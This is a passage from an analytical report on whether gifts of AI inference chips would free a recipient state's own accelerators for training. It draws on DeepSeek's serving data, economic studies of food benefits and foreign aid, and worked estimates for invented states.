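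The 77 to 90 percent of spending outside final runs is an upper limit on the share of research that would fit on scattered chips, because some experiments are large and an unreleased model may have used as big a cluster as a released one. The share spent outside final runs may also be lower for a state well behind the leaders, because it can learn from them which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax's figure is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

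Even so, scattered accelerators can add to a large run indirectly. Suppose a state has 10,000 accelerators in one training cluster, with 1,000 on its final training run and 9,000 on other research. A gift then frees 1,000 more at small sites. The state can move small experiments to those sites and use the 1,000 accelerators this opens up in the main cluster for its final run. Its total training compute rises by 10 percent, but the compute for its final run doubles. Without the gift, doubling it would have meant giving up a ninth of the other research. A supplier that mainly fears one very large run should therefore still worry about released accelerators that could not take part in it.

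Small jobs eventually run out. If half of a state's research suits scattered sites, the state can absorb as many released accelerators as it already has in its training fleet and still expand all its research in proportion. Additional accelerators would either do less valuable small jobs or have to join large runs over slow links, and the average yield would fall.

### DeepSeek's serving fleet in February 2025

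The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published enough data to work through a real case. *Day 6*, its early 2025 description of its serving system, covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February. The company served its V3 and R1 models on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. According to Denain and Wu, an H800 matches the H100's peak arithmetic speed but has worse memory and slower links to other chips.

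The service used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800s. The average is equivalent to 1,814 accelerators, or 43,536 accelerator-hours per day.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the other half of the calculation. Training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048. Of these, 2.664 million went to pre-training, 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 to the training after that. If chips given to DeepSeek had taken over all its serving, and each released H800 had trained as well as one in the original cluster, the average serving fleet could have repeated the run in

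2,788,000 / 43,536 ≈ 64 days.

The original cluster would need about 57 days of continuous use to train the model. DeepSeek was using almost as many accelerators to serve the model as it had used to train it, so moving them all to training would have provided enough compute for nearly six such runs a year.

Using the peak of 278 nodes, or 2,224 accelerators, would bring the time down to 52 days, but this includes some hours that DeepSeek was already using for research. When demand falls at night, DeepSeek moves nodes from serving to research and training. If the 278 nodes are treated as one pool, about 9,840 of its 53,376 accelerator-hours that day were already free for such work, so a gift could not add them.

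The peak would be the right figure for a company that left its spare nodes idle at night, because moving them permanently to training would also put those idle hours to use. The peak also determines how large a gift is needed to free the whole fleet. The given chips would have to carry the load of all 278 nodes at the busiest hour, even though the training gained would correspond to only 226.75 nodes.

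Several facts suggest that the yield would have been close to 1. The serving chips were the same type as the training chips, so c was 1, and DeepSeek was already switching nodes between serving and research every day. Its serving system also needed good links between nodes, because it wrote answers by spreading the model over groups of 18 nodes, or 144 chips, which exchanged data continually. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how DeepSeek trained well on the H800's weaker links by scheduling most of the communication to happen while the chips were calculating.

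DeepSeek did not say whether all its serving nodes shared one fast network, though. If they did not, a training run across all of them might have taken 80 days at a yield of 0.8, or 128 days at a yield of 0.5.

The 64-day figure also excludes the compute needed to invent a new model, because the 2.788 million hours leave out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of research compute as those of the three developers in the table, the research and the run together would have taken the average serving fleet between about 280 days (using MiniMax's share) and 670 days (using OpenAI's).

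The case is almost two years old, and DeepSeek's hardware has changed. The Information reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei's chips after pressure from the Chinese government. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis benchmarked DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's 950DT as well as on Nvidia and AMD chips. These outside tests show that DeepSeek's newer models no longer depend on Nvidia hardware, but they don't show which chips are in DeepSeek's own fleet. V4 has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as V3. A current estimate would need a new count of DeepSeek's chips by type and the training time of a current model. If the fleet now mixes Nvidia and Huawei chips, any run that tried to use both would probably have a lower yield.

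### Training on desktop chips

The H800 is a data-centre chip, and a recipient may have much worse chips that can still train models. In December 2026, Liu reported in *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had found they could train models by linking large numbers of Nvidia chips made for desktop computers. The report relies on three people with direct knowledge of the matter.

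*中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same story, identifies the chip as the RTX PRO 5500, a professional workstation card that complies with American export rules. It adds that in early tests the companies found the cards usable for pre-training small models. The cards have less memory and handle data more slowly than data-centre chips, so a company that compensates by using more of them pays more for power and operation.

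The card's design favours inference. DoNews' *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026) says the card has the same processor as Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, but 84 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and that it reads this memory more slowly than the 5090 does. Its memory speed of about 1.4 terabytes a second is roughly two-fifths of an H100's. The links between cards are a greater handicap for training. Nvidia's preliminary specifications, as reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), list a PCIe connection, the ordinary slot for expansion cards in a PC, which is much slower than the direct links between Nvidia's data-centre chips.

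Chinese companies originally wanted the cards mainly for inference. In October, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million, mostly for that purpose. According to 정, Chinese orders had passed 10 million by December, while planned production was 6 million over the next one to two years. A buyer's stated purpose was therefore a poor guide to what the card could do, even over two months.

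The tests are limited evidence. Nvidia had told customers to expect the first samples only in December, so it is unclear how any company could already have linked many of this card. Some of the tests may have used similar cards that were already on sale. Nobody has published how fast the linked cards trained or how large the models were, so y cannot be estimated from the news reports.

A value near zero is hard to defend for chips better than desktop cards. An H100 freed from serving has much faster memory than those cards and, in a normal server, much faster links to other chips. If companies can pre-train small models on desktop cards, a state can do at least that with released H100s, even if they are several years old and scattered over many sites.

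## Predicting how much the recipient would turn to training

The share moved to training, *a*, is the hardest factor to estimate because it depends on what the recipient wants. A state that could free 5,000 accelerators suitable for training might still use them all to answer more of its citizens' questions. There is no direct evidence from donated AI chips, but economists have long studied what households and governments do when they are given something they already buy.

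### When a gift in kind works like cash

Suppose a household has $2,000 a month and spends $350 of it on food. The government then gives it $200 a month that it can spend only on food. The household can buy $200 of its usual groceries with the benefit and keep $200 of its own money for anything else. Hastings and Shapiro (2018) explain in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* that this makes the benefit equivalent to cash, so standard theory predicts that the household will treat it as cash. Poor American households spend about 10 cents or less of each additional dollar of cash on food, so the $200 should add at most about $20 to the grocery bill.

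The restriction matters only if the household would want less than $200 of food even with the additional money, in which case it ends up with more food than it would have chosen. So a gift acts like cash if it is smaller than what the recipient already spends on the same thing, but a large enough gift has to increase how much of that thing the recipient consumes.

For compute, the equivalent of cash is a general-purpose accelerator, which the recipient can use for either job. Let m be the share of any additional general-purpose accelerators that the recipient would put to training. A gift with capacity G works like G more of them, so the recipient would like to move mG of its own accelerators to training. It has only L that it can move, so

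accelerators moved = min(mG, L).

Dividing this by the release ceiling, min(G, L), gives a. If the gift is no larger than L, a equals m. The table shows a hypothetical state that has 5,000 accelerators in training and 5,000 on inference that the given chips could do. The state would divide any added compute equally between the two.

| Gift capacity (G) | Release ceiling | Moved to training | a | Inference capacity afterwards |
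|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 7,000 |
| 8,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 9,000 |
| 12,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 12,000 |

The gift of 8,000 chips provides more inference capacity than the state now uses, but the state wants more inference as well as more training, so it keeps 1,000 of its own accelerators on inference. Once the gift reaches 10,000 chips, all 5,000 of the state's own accelerators are in training, and any further chips can only add to inference.

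The value of m can differ greatly from the share of compute that a developer already uses for training. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took 74 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. OpenAI's compute spending rose by about $9.2 billion in 2025, but only $3 billion of the increase, or 33 percent, went to R&D. Using the Microsoft charges that Zitron reported for 2025 would raise that share to 57 percent. Neither figure is a true measure of m, because OpenAI's users and revenue were growing at the same time, and a gift of chips would not bring it new users. But the figures suggest that an analyst should look at how a recipient divided its most recent additions of compute, as well as how it divides its whole fleet.

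The recipient's choice also depends on the training yield, y. The recipient has less reason to move the freed accelerators to training if they would perform badly at it, so an analyst who estimates a low y should also lower the estimate of a.

### How households spend food benefits

Hastings and Shapiro tested the theory on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which gives poor American households a monthly sum for groceries. They had purchase records for nearly half a million regular customers of a supermarket chain from February 2006 to December 2012. The records included each customer's payment method, which showed who was using SNAP.

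Households often join SNAP because their circumstances have changed, and that change could also affect their food spending. Hastings and Shapiro therefore made three comparisons. They tracked households' spending in the months before and after joining. They looked at spending as households left the programme, which often happens after a multiple of six months because households must requalify then. They also looked at how spending changed when changes in the law raised benefits in 2008 and 2009.

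In all three comparisons, each dollar of benefits added 50 to 60 cents to spending on food. Hastings and Shapiro used changes in the price of petrol to estimate what the same households did with cash. When petrol took more of their money, the households hardly changed their food spending, which implies that an extra dollar of cash adds no more than 10 cents to it. The gap between benefits and cash remained among households that already spent more on food than they received in benefits, for whom the two should have been equivalent. In theory, at least 90 cents of each dollar of benefits should have gone to other spending, but only 40 to 50 cents did, about half the predicted amount.

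Other studies have found smaller effects on food. Hastings and Shapiro cite an estimate of 30 cents per dollar from a 2013 benefit cut, and one of 16 to 32 cents from the introduction of food stamps. But *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, an analysis of emergency benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, again found about 50 cents. The supermarket data also cover only one chain, so a household that began shopping there more after joining SNAP would appear to be buying more food. National surveys showed only a weak relationship between SNAP and where people shop, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

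Hastings and Shapiro attribute the result to mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on where it came from. People they interviewed at a food pantry often had different plans for additional benefits than for additional cash. Shoppers on SNAP also became less careful with money, using fewer coupons and buying fewer store brands, but only for foods that SNAP covers. The habit need not be strong to produce the result. In the model they fitted to the data, a household would give up only 0.84 percent of its monthly consumption to avoid the discomfort of moving $100 away from its usual food budget.

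### How governments spend foreign aid

Governments have accountants and finance ministries, so we might expect them to substitute more freely than households. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) compared aid with public spending in developing countries from 1971 to 1990. In a sample of 14 countries, each dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents. In a larger sample of 38, it raised spending by only 33 cents, and the governments used the rest to reduce taxes.

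For the 14 countries, they also had data on cheap loans that donors had earmarked for particular sectors. They estimated what share of each loan a government treated as ordinary revenue. The share is 0 if the whole loan went to the sector on top of what the government would have spent there anyway, and 1 if the loan had the same effect as money with no conditions.

| Sector | Using central government spending | Using public investment |
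|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| Energy | 0.65 | no estimate |
| Transport and communication | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The same method's results for education and health were too imprecise to use. A second method confirmed that transport loans stayed in transport, but with one set of data it gave an impossible share of 1.9 for agriculture. The contrast between transport and the other two sectors is therefore more reliable than the individual numbers.

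Feyzioglu and colleagues suggest two reasons why transport was different, though they call the explanation uncertain. Donors often required the government itself to pay for a significant part of a transport project. Transport projects also come in large units, so a government cannot easily build nine-tenths of a bridge and spend the remaining money elsewhere.

Donors worried that aid was paying for weapons, much as a supplier of chips might worry about training. Feyzioglu and colleagues found no sign that aid increased defence spending, but their estimates for defence were imprecise and the effect would have been small anyway. The recipient governments spent about 11 cents of each additional dollar of ordinary revenue on defence, so even aid that worked like cash would have added only about 11 cents per dollar to defence spending. An AI developer's m is likely to be much higher than 0.11,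 because training is one of the two main things it does with its chips.

*Aid and Government Fiscal Behavior* (Morrissey, 2015) reviewed about ten years of studies and concluded that earlier work had overstated how fungible aid is. A major reason is that much aid never passes through the recipient's budget. If a donor builds a clinic itself, the clinic doesn't appear in the government's accounts. A researcher who counts the clinic as aid but finds no matching public spending may wrongly conclude that the government diverted the money.

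According to *Health aid displacement during a decade of conflict (2011–19) in Syria*, Lu and colleagues found that each additional dollar of health aid reduced governments' own health spending by about 43 cents between 1995 and 2006. Morrissey calls their study careful but points out that they had to fill in about 40 percent of the observations on government spending and treated some off-budget aid as if it had gone through the budget. With better data on where aid went, van de Sijpe found that technical assistance, which donors mostly control, displaced only a little of governments' own spending on health and education. The estimates for on-budget aid were too imprecise to show how much spending it displaced.

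Results also vary widely between countries. Morrissey describes Pettersson's study of 57 recipient countries, in which an average of two-thirds of aid for social services ended up elsewhere. For a fifth of the countries, the data could not rule out either complete diversion or none. LSE (2020) summarises an experiment in which aid displaced about a quarter of spending projects, far less than prominent non-experimental studies had suggested.

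Morrissey also finds no evidence that aid does less good where governments divert it. This is reassuring to a donor who wants to reduce poverty, since the government may have moved its own money to something equally useful, but it doesn't address a chip supplier's concern about where the released accelerators go.

### Why gifts stick, and whether chips would

Economists call the tendency of money to stay where a donor puts it the flypaper effect, because the money "sticks where it hits" (*Letting Your Good Intentions Backfill My Budget*, Pacific Standard). The studies of benefits and aid suggest several causes, some of which apply to compute better than others.

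In the aid studies, who controls the aid seems to matter most. Marc (2015), in *The Impact of Aid on Total Government Expenditures*, found that aid inside the budget was partly fungible and aid outside it was not. For chips, the nearest equivalent to aid outside the budget would be a service that the supplier runs itself and that the state had not planned to offer. If the supplier installs chips in rural clinics to transcribe doctors' notes, and no accelerator was doing that work before, the new chips don't free any existing ones for training. Chips that the supplier hands over to a national data centre are much more like aid inside the budget.

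Compute is easier to reallocate in small amounts than the money for a large project such as a bridge, which a government may be unable to shrink. An operator can move accelerators from serving to training one server at a time, as DeepSeek was already doing every night in 2025. A very large model is a partial exception, because the operator must free or keep enough chips to hold a whole copy of it.

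Mental accounting probably influences a company that manages its chips with scheduling software less than it influences a family buying groceries. It may influence a government more if its ministries each own some accelerators. A health ministry that receives chips for its chatbot might use its old H100s for other health work instead of passing them to a national AI laboratory for training, even if the government as a whole would prefer the training.

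Marc found that aid was highly fungible in the short run and only partly so in the long run. A supplier should therefore not assume that the first year after delivery will be safe just because budgets take time to change.

The households substituted half as much as predicted, which could reasonably serve as the low end for a state with a capable AI developer. If such a state would use a third of any additional accelerators for training, *a* would be about 0.17 at that low end and 0.33 if the state substituted as much as predicted. The aid studies are too inconsistent to narrow the range.

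### Unmet demand for serving

A recipient with more users than it can serve may use the given chips to serve them, without moving any of its own accelerators to training. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, ran short of compute in January 2026 because so many people signed up for its coding assistant after it released its GLM-4.7 model. According to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*, the company decided to cap new daily subscriptions at 20 percent of their level at the time. Three weeks later it raised prices for new subscribers by at least 30 percent, as Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*.

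Z.ai's cap is good evidence of unmet demand but weak evidence about a, because Z.ai might not have put new inference chips straight into serving. In the first half of 2025, only about 5 percent of its compute spending went to inference. If research still had most of the chips in January, Z.ai was turning away paying customers when it could have moved chips from research to serve them. A developer with those priorities might well put freed accelerators back into research. However, the split may have changed by January, or the research chips may have been unsuitable for serving.

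OpenAI made the opposite choice in March 2025, when its new image generator became unexpectedly popular. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had taken "a bunch of compute from research" to meet demand, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

OpenAI was evidently willing to give up research to keep its users, which complicates the idea that unmet demand keeps *a* low. If OpenAI had been given inference chips that month, it could have kept the research chips on research. Those chips would count towards the substitution effect, because without the gift they would have been serving users. Brockman did not say how many chips moved or for how long, and he was also arguing publicly for more data centres.

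China provides a clearer example of demand absorbing new capacity. Internet companies and telecoms carriers there bought large numbers of domestic AI chips in 2024, but found that few people wanted to use them. After DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in early 2025, all of the chips went into use, according to an industry figure quoted in Yicai Global's *AI Computing Shifting to Inference May Open New Doors to Chinese Chips*. They met new demand and did not have to replace chips already in use. But without them, some companies might have moved Nvidia chips from training to running R1, and the article doesn't show whether they would have.

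These shortages may become more common. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate how many tokens the world could produce with the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 percent of all AI compute. They calculated how quickly these chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and adjusted the result using 111 real tests of the preceding version. Their estimate depends heavily on the length of the requests.

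| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

They estimated demand by applying the reported AI use of engineers at Apple and staff at Meta to all the software engineers in the world who use AI daily. This gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. They expect supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers process.

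At those rates, demand nearly triples each year relative to supply. With the highest supply estimate and the lowest demand estimate, the world had a hundred times the capacity it needed, and the surplus would last a little over four years. With the lowest supply estimate and the highest demand estimate, demand was already eight times capacity. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's demand are. If many of the additional tokens come from small models, tenfold growth in tokens requires much less than tenfold growth in chips.

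A worldwide shortage might not affect every recipient either. Millions of foreign programmers may pay for a coding assistant, but a chatbot that answers questions about a small country's tax forms has far fewer potential users and may have no unmet demand. If the state running that chatbot were given more chips than its current use requires, it would have little reason to keep using the extra ones for inference.

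### Scarce training chips

A state that cannot buy good training chips has more reason to move the ones it has from inference to training. China's developers are an example. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, whereas for Qwen "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Today, *Stretched thin*, 2026).

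If that is accurate, Qwen's L was more than half its compute, and its researchers would have welcomed any accelerators that a gift freed. But Lin was speaking for a research team. Alibaba had chosen to use most of that compute for customers, and its managers might have used the freed accelerators the same way. His remark is therefore better evidence that L was large than that a was high.

Tencent's plans are closer to the substitution argument. On a 2025 earnings call, its president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough high-end chips to keep training models for "a few more generations" and could use other chips for its growing inference needs, according to *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, a press report from that year. In August, Lau again said Tencent had enough training chips and "many options" for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent goes public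 with pivot to Chinese chips*.

Tencent was thus already planning to assign chips to the jobs they did best, and a gift of inference chips would have fitted easily into that plan. With those chips, Tencent would not have had to divert training chips to serving as the number of users grew. But a company that already has enough training chips gains less from having more. Lau was also reassuring investors about export controls, so he may have overstated how adequate Tencent's supply was.

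ByteDance and Alibaba trained their Doubao and Qwen models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, which cites Financial Times reporting. The article adds that Chinese chips have a more realistic opening in inference than in training. Companies that go abroad for training compute evidently value it highly, so if a gift of inference chips freed training compute at home, they would probably use much of it.

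The gift might then add less to their total training than to their training at home. Suppose a company rents 3,000 accelerators abroad for training, and a gift frees another 3,000 at home. Its total stays the same if it ends the foreign lease, and rises by 3,000 if it keeps the lease. A supplier worried about total training should count only the increase, but one that relies on being able to cut off the company's access to foreign data centres should count all 3,000 accelerators at home as a loss of control.

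A staged delivery would provide better evidence than any of these cases. The supplier could send a tenth of the chips first and ask for records of how the recipient used its accelerators before and after. The recipient would know that getting the rest depended on those records, so it would have reason to shift less compute to training than it otherwise would. The estimate of a would therefore be a lower limit.

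### Money, revenue and chip production

A gift can also fund training even if the state moves no accelerators from inference to training, most simply by saving it money. At the August 2025 price of $1.30 per H100 per hour, a state that no longer has to rent 5,000 H100s for its chatbot saves about $57 million a year, which it can spend on training compute.

Several things reduce this amount. The state still has to pay for the electricity and staff that the given chips need. It may be unable to buy training chips at any price, so the money could go to researchers or data but not directly to compute. The finance ministry may also take the money back, as the governments in Feyzioglu and colleagues' larger sample did when they used two-thirds of their aid to cut taxes. An analyst who has already included planned purchases in L should leave these savings out, because they come from the same 5,000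 accelerators.

Revenue is a slower source of money but could be a larger one. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has published a diagram of a "compute flywheel", in which more compute leads to better products and then to more revenue. Anthropic's inference cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. As a rough estimate, at that ratio and a price of $1.30 per H100-hour, each H100-hour of inference would bring in about $2.17. If the chips provided did the work of 1,000 H100s around the clock, they would earn about $19 million a year. A third of that would let the developer rent about 560 H100s year-round for training.

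Moving a third of 1,000 released accelerators would have added only about 330. The revenue figure is generous because it leaves out running costs and assumes that the developer can find new customers at Anthropic's prices and rent as many training chips as it wants. Z.ai's price rise suggests that it could charge more partly because capacity was scarce, so additional capacity might lower the price. A state that offers its chatbot for free earns nothing from it. Still, the calculation shows that strong demand for serving is only partly reassuring, because it keeps accelerators out of training now but provides money to buy more later.

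Anthropic's growth shows how quickly compute spending can rise at a company with many paying customers. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Investors paid for part of this, so revenue from serving did not cover all of it.

A state that makes its own AI chips can also free some of them for export. In the dispute over H20 sales to China, Leicht argued that each H20 sold would free one comparable Huawei chip for export. China wants to sell complete AI systems abroad, and these have to use Chinese chips. It is unlikely to prioritize exports while its own companies are short of chips for inference, so the shortage protects American firms from a competitor. The Asia Society makes a similar argument about selling better Nvidia chips to Chinese developers.

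Events in 2026 support the first half of this reasoning. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply. But the same shortage makes it unlikely that each H20 would release one Huawei chip. If Chinese companies want 500,000 more chips than they can get, the first 500,000 H20s could all go to meeting that demand without releasing any Huawei chips. Leicht's ratio would apply only to H20s beyond that number.

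Released chips can also stay in the country and train models, if they are capable of it. A chipmaker with orders for both kinds of chip could use its factory time for training chips once the gift has met the need for inference chips. This would take longer to have an effect than a transfer of existing accelerators, because the factory would have to change its production plans. The additional training chips would also be missing from any count of the accelerators that the recipient owned on the day the gift arrived.

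## Estimates for three kinds of recipient

With a value for each factor, an analyst can calculate how much a gift would add to a particular state's training. The three states below are invented. All quantities are in H100s. Every case uses a = 0.5 and y = 0.8, so each accelerator that a gift could free adds the equivalent of 0.4 accelerators to training.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
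| Accelerators in training | 0 | 12,000 | 500,000 |
| Accelerators doing inference | 0 | 8,000 | 500,000 |
| Transferable load (L) | 0 | 6,000 | 400,000 |
| Gift capacity (G) | any | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Release ceiling | 0 | 6,000 | 50,000 |
| Substitution effect | 0 | 2,400 | 20,000 |
| Rise in training | none | 20% | 4% |
| Substitution rate | 0% | 24% | 40% |

State C has about as much compute as Meta's frontier AI lab was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Few countries could match it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Most states that might accept a gift would be more like State A or B.

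### The substitution rate and the rise in training

The last two rows of the table divide the same effect by different things. The substitution rate divides it by the size of the gift, and the proportional rise divides it by the number of accelerators already in training (T):

substitution rate = a × y × min(1, L/G)

rise in training = a × y × min(G, L)/T.

The rate is highest for State C because it has enough inference work to occupy every chip it receives. State B can use only 6,000 of its 10,000 donated chips to replace its own accelerators, and the other 4,000 can only serve new demand. But the rise in training compute is greatest for State B, because the gift could free accelerators equal to half of those it already uses for training, compared with a tenth for State C.

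If the supplier swapped the two gifts, State B would receive 50,000 and still add only 2,400, about 5 percent of the gift. State C would receive 10,000 and add 4,000, which is less than 1 percent of its training fleet.

A supplier worried about total training worldwide should look at the rate, because a chip given to State C adds more training than one given to State B. State C's additional 20,000 is also more than State B's whole training fleet. A supplier worried that a particular state will gain a new capability should look first at the proportional rise.

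Part of the difference in rates comes from using a = 0.5 for both states. The gift would increase State C's inference capacity by 5 percent, to 525,000 accelerators' worth. State B's would rise from 8,000 to 15,000, so the estimate assumes that its users want nearly twice as much service. If State B instead divided any added compute equally between training and inference, as State C does here, it would move 5,000 accelerators to training. That would add 4,000 training equivalents, a rise of 33 percent, and its rate would be 40 percent, the same as State C's.

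The 20 percent figure for State B is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless the state has many users waiting, as some developers do. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its Sora video model partly to free compute, and that Anthropic was metering use during the busiest weekday hours.

### Data, judgement and the range of results

For a real recipient, some of these inputs could come from data. The division of each invented fleet is close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's in 2025. A supplier could determine G with a trial on the recipient's own requests. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic, which gives a better first guess than H100 equivalents do. An inventory would give L, and a test run on a sample of the accelerators would give a reasonable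 estimate of y.

Without an inventory, even estimating the size of the fleet takes a lot of judgement. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from the work that Chinese AI services do, which it estimates would keep 237,000 H100 equivalents running continuously. It assumes deployed inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, which implies 431,000 of them, and adds 128,000 for training. It then assumes only a fifth of the country's chips are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next run. This gives a total of 2.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate from shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign cloud access came to 2.7 million. But the first method would give 5.6 million if a tenth of the chips were working and 1.9 million if three-tenths were, a difference of more than three times State C's entire fleet.

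These uncertainties affect the rise in training more than the rate. If State C had ChinaTalk's 128,000 training chips instead of 500,000, the same gift would still add 20,000 training equivalents, but training would rise by 16 percent instead of 4. ChinaTalk assumes that a training cluster trains for about four months a year and otherwise sits idle or does inference. A state with many idle training chips could already be training more, so freeing others might add very little.

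Nothing measured before delivery can determine a, so the value of 0.5 is a judgement. The assumptions that three-quarters of State B's inference and four-fifths of State C's could move to the given chips are also judgements. The table shows how State B's result changes with a and y. The value of 0.17 for a is the low end suggested earlier for a state with a capable developer, and a yield of 0.5 would suit accelerators that lose half their useful speed to slow links.

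| Share moved to training (a) | y = 0.5 | y = 0.8 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 510 | 820 | 1,020 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 |

State B's training could therefore rise by zero to 50 percent. State C's could rise by zero to 50,000 training equivalents, or up to 10 percent.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, doubling a has the same effect as doubling y. But a is more important because it is much less certain. Raising a from 0.17 to 1 multiplies the result by about six, while raising the yield from 0.5 to 1 doubles it.

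The importance of L and G depends on the recipient. State B's result would be the same for any gift above 6,000, but it would fall by a third if only 4,000 of its accelerators were doing work that the given chips could take over. State C's result would be the same whether L were 100,000 or 400,000, but any error in G would cause a proportional error in the result. If State C were given 50,000 H20s, they might replace between about 12,800 and 60,000 H100s and add 5,100 to 24,000 training equivalents, depending on how much time its accelerators spend processing prompts. That range is almost as wide as the range for a, but a trial could narrow it within weeks.

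An analyst should therefore first check whether L is close to zero, because the other factors hardly matter if it is. The analyst should then spend most of their effort estimating a.

### Repeated gifts and growing demand

If State B's transferable load stayed at 6,000, a second gift of 10,000 could not free any more accelerators than the first could. It could still raise *a*, because the donated chips would be able to do more than three times the work the state had moved to them, leaving it little reason to keep its own accelerators on inference. At a yield of 0.8, the two gifts together could add at most 4,800 training equivalents.

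But serving loads have been growing quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that worldwide token use is growing about fivefold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The next table assumes slower growth, with State B doubling its training fleet and its transferable load every year. It compares a single gift of 10,000 with an annual gift of 10,000. The percentages show how much larger State B's training fleet is than it would have been without any gifts.

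| Years after first delivery | Training fleet without gifts | Transferable load | Added by one gift | Added by yearly gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 (20%) | 2,400 (20%) |
| 1 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 (17%) | 4,800 (20%) |
| 2 | 48,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 (8%) | 9,600 (20%) |
| 3 | 96,000 | 48,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 16,000 (17%) |

The single gift adds more after a year than it did on arrival because State B then has enough inference work to use all of it, which raises the substitution rate from 24 to 40 percent. After that, the effect stays at 4,000 while the fleet keeps growing, so the gift matters less each year. Yearly gifts keep the rise near 20 percent as long as their combined capacity keeps up with the inference load.

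The result is worse for the supplier if inference grows and training does not. ChinaTalk's scenarios for 2026 keep the training pool flat while inference grows two-, five- or tenfold. If State B's training fleet stayed at 12,000 while its transferable load doubled, the single gift would raise its training by 33 percent after a year.

The supplier should also take new measurements for each shipment. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A supplier that sent the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic every year could therefore be sending much more inference capacity each time.

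A state that cannot buy accelerators fast enough may have to take some from training to serve its users. Suppose demand in State B grows by 4,000 accelerators' worth, and without the gift the state would meet half of it by moving 2,000 accelerators out of training. The gift includes 4,000 accelerators' worth of spare capacity, so the state does not have to move them. Training rises to 14,400 accelerators instead of falling to 10,000, so the gift's effect is 4,400. An inspector who compared the training fleet before and after delivery would find an increase of only 2,400.

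### Purchases that go to training instead

State A's result of zero holds only if it has no chips on order. Suppose it had ordered 2,000 H100s to run a public chatbot, and then receives inference-only chips that can do the work of 3,000 H100s. Its transferable load is then 2,000. If it still takes delivery of the H100s and uses half of them for training at a yield of 0.8, it gains 800 training equivalents. This gain can't be expressed as a percentage increase because State A was doing no training before.

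Ordering another 4,000 serving accelerators would raise State B's transferable load to 10,000 and its substitution effect from 2,400 to 4,000. The same order would not change State C's substitution effect, because the size of the gift already limits it.

A state may value an order it has already placed for training chips more than the money it would save by cancelling. The think tank CNAS (2026) says chip production is limiting how fast the world can build AI computing capacity, and expects new factories to take years. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent that year. A state that cancelled its order might be unable to afford training chips later, so a supplier should ask about existing orders before it asks about budgets.

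### When a small rise matters

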